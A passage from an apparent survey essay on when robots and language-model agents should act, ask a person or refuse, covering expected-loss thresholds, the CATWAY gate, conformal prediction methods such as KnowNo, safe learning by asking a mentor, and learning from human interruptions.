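Horvitz stressed that the thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is concentrating on other work, so LookOut should then require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. A robot's question is likewise more disruptive when the owner is bathing a baby than when the owner is reading the paper.

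### A robot that has just failed

Pathak and Krishna work out the threshold for asking when a robot has already failed at something, for instance by letting an object slip out of its gripper. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask a person what went wrong. They count the right repair as 1 retry, a wrong repair as 10 and a question as 3. After a wrong repair, the robot still has to carry out the right one. They assume the person names the true cause 80 per cent of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15 per cent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time.

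Let r be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. The expected costs are

- acting: r · 1 + (1 − r) · 11 = 11 − 10r
- asking: 3 + 0.80 · 1 + 0.15 · (11 − 10r) + 0.05 · 11 = 6 − 1.5r

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when r, the probability that the robot is right, is 5/8.5, or about 0.588. Below that, the robot should ask. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should go ahead with the repair.

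The threshold falls sharply as the penalty for asking a question rises, from 0.82 at a penalty of 1 to 0.24 at a penalty of 6. Above a penalty of 8, the robot should never ask, because even if its diagnosis were always wrong, the total penalty would be 11 for acting and more than 11 for asking.

Pathak and Krishna treat r as a property of the robot, not of the situation, so a robot that interprets its camera images badly should ask even if the images show the cause plainly. They recommend that installers measure r by staging failures before deployment, because the vision-language models they tested could not judge their own reliability.

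They also include a third option, in which the robot consults another of its own sensors for a penalty of 0.5, a sixth of the penalty for asking a question. The home robot could similarly use a moisture sensor on its wheels, and it would not need to ask if they had dried.

### Putting a price on refusal

Pathak and Krishna's robot has no option to refuse. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives refusal a price of its own. CATWAY is software that decides whether a robot controlled by a language model should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An instruction can be *clear*, *ambiguous*, *infeasible* or *unsafe*, where unsafe means that it breaks a written safety rule or comes from someone without authority. The operator sets a loss for each combination:

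| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction is 2 rather than 1 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The penalty for refusing a clear instruction is four times the penalty for asking about it, since a robot that often refuses is of little use.

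The thresholds follow from the table. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability c, or unsafe. Executing it has an expected loss of 20(1 − c), and asking has an expected loss of c + 2(1 − c). Executing is better than asking only if c is greater than 18/19, or about 95 per cent. Refusing has an expected loss of 4c and is best if c is below 2/5. The robot asks when c is between 40 and 95 per cent. If the instruction is instead either clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it when c is above 5/6 and never refuses, because asking always has a lower expected loss than refusing.

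If an operator raises the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100, the first threshold moves to 98/99 and the refusal threshold stays the same. The robot then asks more questions but doesn't refuse more often.

### Where CATWAY gets its probabilities

CATWAY has a language model classify each instruction ten times, with some randomness, and counts the votes, because a single answer to "is this instruction clear?" is not a probability. The model then rates the instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting categories, turns the votes and ratings into four probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions and did not change it afterwards.

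The ratings are necessary because the votes were unanimous on 74 to 98 per cent of these instructions, depending on the model. Ten votes out of ten for "clear" do not show whether the chance of an unsafe instruction is 1 per cent or 5. If a gate relies on votes alone, the probability it gives the other three conditions after a unanimous vote depends only on a smoothing number added to every vote count. With the losses above, the robot executes a unanimously clear instruction if that number is below 5/12 and asks about it otherwise. For two of the six model set-ups, the fitted number was slightly above 5/12, so with votes alone those robots always asked before carrying out a clear instruction.

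### What CATWAY gained

Derner tested three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The test instructions came from households, from two settings new to the software (a production cell and an indoor delivery robot), and from TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation commands by other researchers. The table gives the average loss per instruction.

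| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Plain prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Language model with no gate | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

Derner compared CATWAY with each of the two prompts and with the ungated model in each of the six set-ups. CATWAY's loss was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons, 9 of 18 in the new settings, and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly higher.

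The test sets contained 142 unsafe instructions, which gave 852 decisions across the six set-ups. CATWAY refused 849 times and asked 3 times. It executed none of the instructions, even after a scripted person insisted, so a mistaken "fine", which undermines the calculation in the rug example, did no harm here. The prompt that stated the losses let five unsafe instructions through, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

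On tasks other than household instructions, CATWAY's gain over that prompt was significant in only two of the six set-ups. CATWAY also did not differ significantly on those tasks from a rule based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. A designer whose model follows stated costs well may therefore get much of the benefit from one good prompt, which takes one call to the model instead of eleven. CATWAY was also more cautious than the plain prompt, carrying out 72 per cent of clear household instructions without asking, compared with 92 per cent for the plain prompt.

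These results offer little guidance on side effects such as a wet rug. "Return to your charger" is a clear instruction, and CATWAY would classify it as unsafe only if someone had written a rule about wet wheels. Derner also tested decisions about text, with no robot carrying them out. The method of calculating thresholds from stated losses could still be used. To apply it to side effects, a designer would have to add a fifth column for instructions that are clear and permitted but have a consequence the owner would mind.

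### A question soon after the last one

All these sums use a fixed price for a question, but a second question a minute after the first is more annoying than one the next day. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, let the price fall with time. If t is the time since the last question and T is how long the price takes to reach its minimum, then

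C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · t/T

until t reaches T, and C_min after that. Their robot helps somebody cook without knowing which dish the person has in mind. It asks when its uncertainty about the dish exceeds this price, which it scales up with the number of dishes still possible.

In 967 simulated meals, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per meal. It made 3.12 or 4.10 mistakes per meal, depending on the language model, compared with 4.90 when it could not ask. This improvement does not show that the falling penalty for asking helped, because Ghose and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed penalty.

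The rug calculation can also include the falling penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 9 immediately after the last question and falls steadily to 1 over eight minutes. After four minutes it is 5, and the robot should ask if the chance of a mark is between 5.6 and 50 per cent. If the robot puts that chance at 3 per cent, it should not ask until more than six minutes have passed. Until then, in this calculation, it should cross the rug, because 3 per cent is below the 10 per cent at which it would stay off. The rug therefore gets less protection just because the robot has recently asked about something else. A robot that can wait a few minutes, or ask two questions together, avoids this.

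How disruptive a question is also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person. If an agent finds missing information by itself, the person can help more with the other tasks. An agent with other work to do can also carry on while it waits for an answer. A question from one of ten warehouse robots may therefore leave the person less able to help the other nine, while delaying the robot that asks very little.

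### Choosing questions and route together

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, reduce the number of questions by planning them along with the route. Their robot, a drone for search and rescue, first looks for the best path under different assumptions about which uncertain obstacles it can pass. Like the permission rule's search for relevant features, this leaves out every obstacle that no best path touches. The drone then works out the cheapest way of questioning the operator. Each round of questions costs 10, plus 1 for every obstacle it covers. If s is what the drone knows and U is the group of obstacles it asks about next, the lowest expected cost is

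V(s) = min over U of [10 + |U| + expected V(s after the answers)]

V here stands for the cost of asking, not the value of a trip. That cost is 0 once all the remaining possibilities lead to the same path.

The robot can reach the warehouse bin by pushing the carton aside (the fastest route), nudging the trolley, or using the next aisle. Asking about both the carton and the trolley in one round carries an interruption penalty of 12. Asking about the carton alone carries a penalty of 11, and if the worker says no, the robot needs a second round with another penalty of 11. Asking about the carton alone therefore has a lower penalty on average only if the chance of a "yes" is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Asking about the trolley first is never sensible, because the robot has to find out about the carton whatever the worker says about the trolley.

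Fang and colleagues tested a real drone on three spoken commands. It asked an average of 1.3 questions per command, while a drone that asked about every uncertainty averaged 2.7. Both completed all three missions, and a drone that never asked completed one. Three missions in one room are not much evidence, but in 25 simulated scenarios the drone also succeeded every time and asked less than half as many questions.

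The drone keeps asking until it knows which path is best, even if that path is only one step shorter, because the method does not weigh the benefit of a better path against the burden of asking. A warehouse robot using this method would call a worker over even though the carton and trolley routes differ by only 6 seconds. The rug calculation could prevent this if the planner stopped asking once the expected saving was smaller than the burden of another round of questions.

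### Prices that somebody made up

Critics can fairly say that the numbers in these calculations are invented. Pathak and Krishna assume theirs, Derner calls the loss table a stated preference, and Fang and colleagues set theirs to 10 and 1. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) have a robot ask when the value of an answer exceeds a threshold, but they choose the threshold to produce the number of questions they want, so it no longer represents the value of anyone's time.

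One reply is that no robot avoids the problem. Horvitz points out that a threshold someone sets directly still implies values for the outcomes. A designer who tells a robot to ask below 80 per cent confidence has assumed how bad an interruption is compared with a mistake, without knowing what that assumption is. LookOut let users enter either the values or the two thresholds, whichever they found easier.

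Misjudging C, the loss from asking a question, also does limited damage. If a robot puts C at 1 when it is really 3, the error adds at most 2 to its expected loss. When Derner varied the losses, CATWAY still beat the two prompts and the ungated model in nearly all of the household comparisons. Misjudging harm is more serious. If the robot puts the loss from a mark on the rug at 100, but the rug is an heirloom and the true loss is 1,000, then at a 1 per cent risk it expects to lose 1 and crosses. The real expected loss is 10, and asking would have reduced it to about 1.

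Records can help estimate how much of a burden some questions are. Horvitz and Paek (2007) used logs from a telephone system that routed callers by speech recognition to predict how a call would turn out and how long it would take. The system's decision to transfer a caller to a human receptionist also depended on how busy the receptionists were. A warehouse could log the time from each robot's question to the worker's return to other work. A household's annoyance is harder to log, and researchers have measured the burden of questions on people in other ways.

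### Very large harms

A severe enough harm can determine whether the robot asks, even if that harm is very unlikely. Suppose a wet wheel might reach a socket in the floor and start a fire, with a harm of 100,000, and each question counts as a harm of 1. The robot should then ask whenever the chance of a fire is above roughly 1 in 100,000. It will ask before every movement across the floor if its model estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000 per movement, but never if the estimate is 1 in 200,000. Nobody could tell which estimate is closer to the truth without watching hundreds of thousands of movements.

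Supporters of this calculation can reply that a robot that might burn down the house should ask often. This is convincing if the danger is confined to one socket, because one answer from the owner settles the matter. It is much less convincing if the model assigns a tiny chance of disaster to everything the robot does, because the owner would soon stop reading the questions.

It is better to leave catastrophes out of the expected-loss calculation. Derner tested a version of CATWAY with a cap, which forbids execution when the estimated probability that an instruction is unsafe exceeds a set limit, however the losses compare. The extra caution had almost no effect on the average loss, changing it by at most 0.004. CATWAY had executed no unsafe instructions without the cap, so the test could not show an improvement in safety. Locking whatever the robot might destroy has a similar effect and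 requires no probability estimate. The calculation then only has to cover moderate harms, whose frequency people can estimate.

### Harms without a probability

The calculation needs a value for p, but a robot that has never associated wet wheels with stains has none, so in practice it treats p as zero and drives across the rug. Better calculation does not help, because REVOIR can value a question only by generating hypothetical users who would answer it differently. If the language model generates no user who cares about the rug, REVOIR assigns no value to asking about it.

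A designer could set aside some probability for dangers that the robot has not thought of, but this reserve is the same for every movement. With the figures for the rug, a reserve of 1 per cent is just under the lower limit, so the robot never asks about anything it considers safe. A reserve of 1.2 per cent is just over the limit, so the robot asks about everything. This happened in Derner's two failed set-ups, where the smoothing number reserved slightly too much probability for conditions that nobody had voted for, and every clear instruction led to a question.

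Pathak and Krishna's advice to measure reliability from outside is a partial answer. If testers run the robot in a furnished flat and count how often it damages something when its own model predicts no harm, the count includes dangers that the robot cannot represent. A separate error rate for each type of movement, such as driving from a hard floor onto fabric, would also avoid the all-or-nothing reserve. But these measurements cover only the kinds of damage that the testers staged or noticed, and a home with a tatami floor may have none of the surfaces they tried.

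The robot could also use the permission rule's trigger, starting the calculation for any change nobody has approved, such as dirt on the rug. The designer would base the starting value of p on how often owners in other homes have objected to that kind of change. The robot would then ask about the rug but not about every footprint on the doormat, provided its description of the hall includes the state of the rug.

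## The view that a robot should ask often enough to guarantee a low error rate

On the statistical view, a designer only needs to know how often the owner would accept a mistake, for example one time in twenty. The designer measures how the robot's confidence scores relate to right and wrong decisions, then sets the robot to ask just often enough to keep mistakes below that rate. Most owners could name an acceptable rate, though few could say how many interruptions a clean rug is worth. The owner can also check the result by counting mistakes.

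The main tool is conformal prediction, which uses a language model's scores for possible answers to build a set that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. If the model is overconfident or confused, the robot asks more questions, but the error rate stays where the designer set it as long as new situations resemble those used for calibration.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, has the model propose four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". It then has the model choose the right option, and scores each option by the probability the model gives its letter. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because a longer sentence tends to get a lower probability regardless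 of its meaning.

The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cutoff comes from a *calibration set*, a collection of N situations in which a person has marked the right option. Let f(x, y) be the model's score for option y in situation x. For each situation in the set, KnowNo calculates how badly the model did on the right option yᵢ:

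κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

If ε is the error rate that the owner allows, q̂ is the k-th smallest of these numbers, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose the owner allows one mistake in five and has labelled nine situations. The model's scores for the right option were 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, the eighth-smallest κ is 0.65, and the cutoff is 0.35.

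| Situation | Option | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet wheels | Cross the rug | 0.52 | Yes |
| | Go around the rug | 0.41 | Yes |
| | Wait for the wheels to dry | 0.05 | No |
| Blocked bin | Push the carton aside | 0.81 | Yes |
| | Use the next aisle | 0.12 | No |

The home robot has two options left, so it asks. The warehouse robot has one, so it pushes the carton without asking.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It falls below the cutoff only if it is one of the two lowest, which has a 2 in 10 chance. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even if a score of 0.8 doesn't mean being right 80 per cent of the time.

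Stricter limits need more examples. The robot needs at least 19 examples to set a cutoff if the owner allows one mistake in twenty, and at least 999 if the owner allows one in a thousand. With fewer, it has to keep every option.

A small calibration set may also be unrepresentative by chance. If the owner wants the robot to keep the right option 80 per cent of the time and the calibration set has nine examples, there is about a 7 per cent chance that the true rate is below 60 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and tightened the cutoff until they could be 99 per cent confident of reaching the target.

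The chance of an error grows when a task involves several decisions. If a robot made ten decisions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, it would get the whole task right only about 60 per cent of the time. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one calibration example and records the lowest score that any right option received along the way, so that the error limit applies to the whole task rather than to each decision.

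### The first robot tests

In 2023, Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model. A robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. A mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85 per cent. Some of the kitchen instructions were risky, such as one to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal.

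"Robots That Ask For Help" compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the highest-scoring, until their scores add up to a chosen total. That total was set so that both methods would plan about equally well and differ mainly in how many questions they asked.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
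| | Simple rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No questions | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No questions | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions, but it still asked about two-thirds of the kitchen tasks. In the toy-food test, it asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning without the robot, using GPT-3.5, which tended to favour some letters over others. The right plan was still available 87 per cent of the time, but KnowNo needed help with 86 per cent of tasks.

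The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so a robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. This is why the kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks.

### Adding safety reasoning to the scores

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to improve the scores themselves. People first marked the acceptable options in a set of example tasks, and a language model explained why each was acceptable. When the robot gets a new instruction, it retrieves the three most similar examples and uses their explanations to reason about which options are safe and fit the request. It then scores the options and applies a conformal cutoff.

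This can alert the robot to harms that the instruction doesn't mention. A robot asked to bake bread might otherwise choose a plastic tray, which would melt in the oven. An example about an umbrella dripping on a carpet might be similar enough to help with the rug, if somebody had included one.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 safety-focused household tasks. The target success rate was 85 per cent, and a question counted as a success if the options it offered included the right one.

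| Result | KnowNo | Introspective, with guarantee | Introspective, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked although the task was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when it did not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Chose an unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The reasoning eliminated most unnecessary questions but did not clearly make the robot safer, since the counts of unsafe choices were two, three and one out of 200.

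For side effects, the fourth row matters more than the success rate. When KnowNo acted without asking, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Its overall success rate was still close to the target because it asked about most tasks, and nearly all of those counted as successes. The guarantee doesn't separately limit the error rate for unaided actions, which are the ones that could stain a rug, though an owner who hears "85 per cent" may think it does.

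The version without a guarantee, in which the language model names the options it considers acceptable, did better on almost every measure. It succeeded in 193 of 200 tasks, which is enough to be 99 per cent confident that its true success rate on such tasks is above 90 per cent. Ordinary testing can therefore also support a claim about error rates, under the same assumption that future tasks resemble the test. Conformal prediction adds a setting that the owner can adjust. If the simpler version's measured success rate had been 75 per cent, the owner would have had no direct way to raise it.

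### Doubt about the instruction and doubt about the robot's skill

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Before moving, their robot samples ten possible movements from its control software and uses a learned simulator to predict each one's outcome. A vision-language model then describes each predicted outcome, for instance that the block goes into the right-hand hole. These descriptions and "none of the above" become the options in a multiple-choice question.

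A conformal cutoff then determines what the robot does:

- If one outcome is left, the robot carries out the movement that leads to it.
- If several options are left, the robot asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movement, and later learns from the correction.

Vision-language models tend to be too sure of the obvious reading, so Yuan and colleagues changed how the model produces its scores. It first lists what the person might want, with a probability for each possibility θ, and then scores the options under each one:

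P(option) = Σ P(option | θ) · P(θ)

Suppose a person asks the robot to put the block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole. If asked directly, the model may assign nearly all the probability to the right-hand hole. If it first estimates a 15 per cent chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a score of about 0.15, because no sampled movement suits a left-handed person. With a cutoff of 0.10, the robot would then ask.

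Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases and tested it on 40, half of them with ambiguous instructions, again with a target of 85 per cent. In one test, a robot arm placed a cup in one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, it succeeded 35 per cent of the time on its own and 50 per cent when an uncalibrated model chose among its movements. Success rose to 65 per cent when the robot could ask questions and to 80 per cent after it had also learned from corrections. Each increase was only three more successes in 20 trials. When results for both kinds of instruction were combined, the cup task reached the target, but a block-insertion task and a simulated task fell slightly short.

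The robot also needed less hands-on correction. With the cup, a person steered it 6 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked for help because several versions of its control software disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as a single time step of steering, so these figures are a poor measure of how disruptive the questions were.

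Describing predicted outcomes is better for identifying side effects than listing actions. KnowNo's options are actions such as "return to the charger", which don't mention the rug. A description of the predicted outcome could include a damp track across it. However, Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions are right and the descriptions complete. A model describing whether the robot reached its charger may not mention the floor.

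### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot with a fixed error rate keeps making mistakes for as long as it is in the house. If one of them breaks an heirloom, the robot can't make up for it by being careful afterwards.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether a learner can do better than this. They wanted the learner's total chance of irreparable harm, which they call catastrophe, to approach that of a careful human mentor, even as the learner needed the mentor less and less.

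In their mathematical setting, the learner faces T situations one after another. In each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he or she would do. Let μₜ be the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all the steps is

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Small risks add up over many steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within 10,000 steps is 63 per cent. The learner can see that nothing broke, but not how likely a breakage was. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

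The first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the learner asks shrinks to zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the right action in each one independent of the rest. If there are many more regions than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. A house would match this worst case if every floor tile had its own unrelated rule about wet wheels.

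Real houses are more regular, and the second theorem relies on that. It assumes that the mentor's choices follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. Then for any other situation x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

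where L is a fixed number. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as T grows.

The learner mostly follows whichever rules have best matched the mentor's answers so far, and occasionally asks at random to improve that choice. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not shown it in a sufficiently similar situation. Each answer makes similar situations familiar too, so if situations vary only within limits, a limited number of answers can cover them all. Unfamiliar situations therefore become rare as the number of steps grows.

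The learner still makes mistakes, but only in familiar situations, where local generalization limits the harm. When the series of steps is longer, a situation must be more similar to earlier ones to count as familiar. The harm from each mistake then shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to learners that also have a task to do, in a world where one wrong step can put good outcomes permanently out of reach. On average, the learner's reward per step approaches the mentor's. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as

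T^(−1/(2n + 2))

If one number describes the robot's situation, this is 10 per cent after 10,000 steps and 3 per cent after a million, ignoring constant factors. With ten numbers, it is 66 per cent after 10,000 steps, 53 per cent after a million, and 10 per cent only after 10²² steps. Describing a kitchen takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest giving the learner recorded examples at the start so that it has less to ask about. The theorem shows that a robot can in principle stay safe while becoming more independent, but not that it would stop asking questions in a household.

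The learner also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing detector can do. Suppose the owner let the robot cross the rug yesterday, when its wheels were dry, and today they are wet. If the robot judges similarity by its camera images, the two situations look almost identical, so it crosses without asking. The theorem would apply only if the robot's similarity measure put wet and dry wheels far apart, and somebody would have to know that wetness matters.

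### An average over many decisions

KnowNo's guarantee also depends on assumptions that may not hold in the rug case. One is that the owner cares about the average error rate. Suppose the home robot makes 4 per cent of its decisions at the edge of a rug when its wheels are wet, and it wrongly drives over the rug every time. If it gets 99 per cent of its other decisions right, its overall error rate is just under 5 per cent, which is still within a limit of one mistake in twenty.

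The error rate also counts a ruined rug and a plate on the wrong shelf as one mistake each. Derner objects that conformal prediction makes guarantees about sets of labels but not about how much harm the resulting actions do. Like any threshold set directly, the limit on the error rate also implies a judgment about how many questions are worth asking to avoid a mistake.

A defender can reply that the owner may set different error limits for different decisions, such as one in five for shelving and one in a thousand for anything that might cause permanent damage. This answers much of the objection, but each group of decisions then needs its own calibration set. The one-in-a-thousand limit would require someone to label at least 999 situations in which the robot might break or stain something.

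### Calibration in one home, use in another

The argument about ranks also fails if new situations come from a different source than the calibration set. If that set comes from flats with tiled floors, it contains no information about how the model scores options near wool rugs. Derner points out that the guarantee no longer holds after such a change. On *AmbiK* (2025), a set of ambiguous kitchen tasks, KnowNo and the other methods tested performed much worse than they had on KnowNo's own tasks, which the AmbiK researchers suspect were too simple and uniform.

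Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the home where it will work, with the owner stating what they wanted. The researchers took about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single decisions, and four hours for tasks with several steps. An owner might accept that once, but probably not again after a small change such as a new rug. Waiting for 400 real situations to arise would also take much longer than labelling them.

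A robot may still perform well in conditions that the guarantee does not cover. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that fewer options reach the cutoff, and the robot needed help substantially less often as a result. In tests on a real robot, the method remained robust when tasks and surroundings differed from those used for training and calibration. This is encouraging, but the result covers only the changes tested, and an owner who moves the robot to a different kind of home no longer has a guarantee.

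### Harms that are not among the options

The most serious problem is that the error rate includes only mistakes that somebody has labelled as mistakes. Suppose a robot's options are "return to the charger", "wait in the kitchen" and "keep mopping". Someone labelling the calibration examples from a written description will mark "return to the charger" as right, because the description does not mention wet wheels. The robot can then get a perfect score even if it leaves a track across the rug every time.

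KnowNo's fifth choice, "an option not listed here", partly solves this. An owner who sees the wet wheels can choose it and explain that the robot should go around. But the language model has not detected the danger, so it might give this choice a score of only 0.02.

With 400 examples and a limit of one mistake in twenty, the cutoff is the twentieth-lowest score. If 15 of the examples contain such a hidden danger, the cutoff depends on the ordinary examples and may be about 0.30, so the robot ignores the hidden dangers. If 25 examples contain one, the cutoff drops to 0.02, and the robot asks about nearly everything. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it cannot make the robot ask about the rug in particular unless the model's scores differ between a dangerous crossing and a harmless one.

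Defenders can fairly reply that this is a fault in the scores, and that the cutoff will work with better ones. Introspective planning and predicted outcomes both give the model better information. A designer could combine them with the permission rule by having the model describe every change to a floor or an object, including changes unrelated to the task. One option would then be "The robot reaches its charger and leaves a damp track on the rug", which an owner labelling the examples could recognise as wrong.

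## The view that a robot should act and learn from being interrupted

Supporters of a fourth view let the person decide when to step in, whereas the earlier views leave that decision to the robot. The home robot sets off for its charger and keeps going unless someone objects. If the owner sees its wet wheels nearing the rug and calls out, the robot stops and learns from the interruption.

This view is attractive because people notice harms that the robot's model leaves out. Permissions, probabilities and answer options do not help with a danger the robot cannot represent, but the owner can see wet wheels without knowing anything about the model. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about a driver supervising a self-driving car, who has many sources of information that the software lacks.

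Stopping a robot can also be easier than answering its questions. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that people may struggle to approve or reject single actions out of context, because they have little idea of what the robot is doing overall. Somebody watching the robot approach the rug has that context. A person may not even need words to correct a robot arm. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes factory workers who push or twist an arm to fix the part of its movement that went wrong. A warehouse worker could hold back an arm that was about to shove the carton.

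### How an interruption becomes data

In the *corrections* method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot carries out its usual plan while someone watches. If the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the robot and name another action for that situation. If every possible action would do some harm, they name the least harmful one. The robot then continues until it finishes or the person stops it again.

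The robot records a penalty of 0 for any action that nobody interrupts. After an interruption, it records 0 for the action that the person named and a fixed penalty for every other action in that situation. In the experiments, the fixed penalty was 10, the same as for a severe side effect. At the edge of the rug, the record might look like this:

| Action | What the owner did | Penalty recorded |
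|---|---|---|
| Roll forward onto the rug | Stopped the robot | 10 |
| Turn left along the wall | Told the robot to do this | 0 |
| Turn right along the wall | Nothing | 10 |
| Wait for the wheels to dry | Nothing | 10 |

The last two penalties are guesses. The owner might have been just as happy for the robot to turn right or wait, and Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased in this way. Mehta and Losey interpret a correction more cautiously. Their robot generates slightly altered versions of the movement the person showed it and learns to score the person's version higher. It would conclude that turning left is better than similar routes, but not that waiting is bad.

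Saisubramanian and colleagues then use the recorded penalties to predict other penalties, and the robot plans again within its slack, which is the amount of task reward it may give up. What it learns depends on how it describes the situation. If the description includes the type of floor but not whether the wheels are wet, one shout at the edge of the rug may teach the robot to avoid rugs even when its wheels are dry.

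### Corrections compared with other kinds of feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared corrections with four other ways of learning the penalties.

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | Gives the exact penalty for an action the robot picks at random | Few people can put a number on a stain |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action that has a side effect | The robot cannot tell mild harm from severe harm |
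| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | The robot never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | Watches, and stops the robot when necessary | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | Shows the robot how to do the whole task | The robot learns nothing about situations the person never visits |

A robot that learns from demonstrations compares its plan with what the person did. Wherever the two differ, it assumes its own action was harmful.

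The first test was the box-pushing task with the rug. In the second, a simulated car had to reach its destination quickly but splashed water if it drove through a puddle at high speed. A splash counted as severe harm if a pedestrian was nearby and as mild harm otherwise. The car could always avoid splashing by slowing down, which raised the penalty for each move from 1 to 2. Each task had five layouts, and the feedback budget went up to 7,000 queries.

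Corrections needed the least feedback to reduce side effects. Strict approval and random questions both greatly reduced them after 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the robot kept causing mild harm. Demonstrations worked better than no feedback, but more demonstrations did not reliably improve the results.

The ranking changed when the box-pushing robot could not avoid every side effect. Demonstrations did about as well as the other methods, but strict approval did worse, because a robot that penalizes mild and severe harm equally has no reason to choose the mild one. A warehouse robot that has to move either a carton or a trolley therefore needs feedback about which is worse to move, not just a "no" to both.

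These results probably make corrections look more effective than they are. The budget counts pieces of feedback but not the hours somebody spends watching, and the simulated supervisor noticed every harmful action in time. The box-pushing robot also had very little to learn, because its penalty model used only two facts: whether the robot was pushing the box and what kind of surface was under it. A few interruptions could cover every combination of those facts, but a furnished home has many more combinations to learn.

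### Choosing where to ask and in what form

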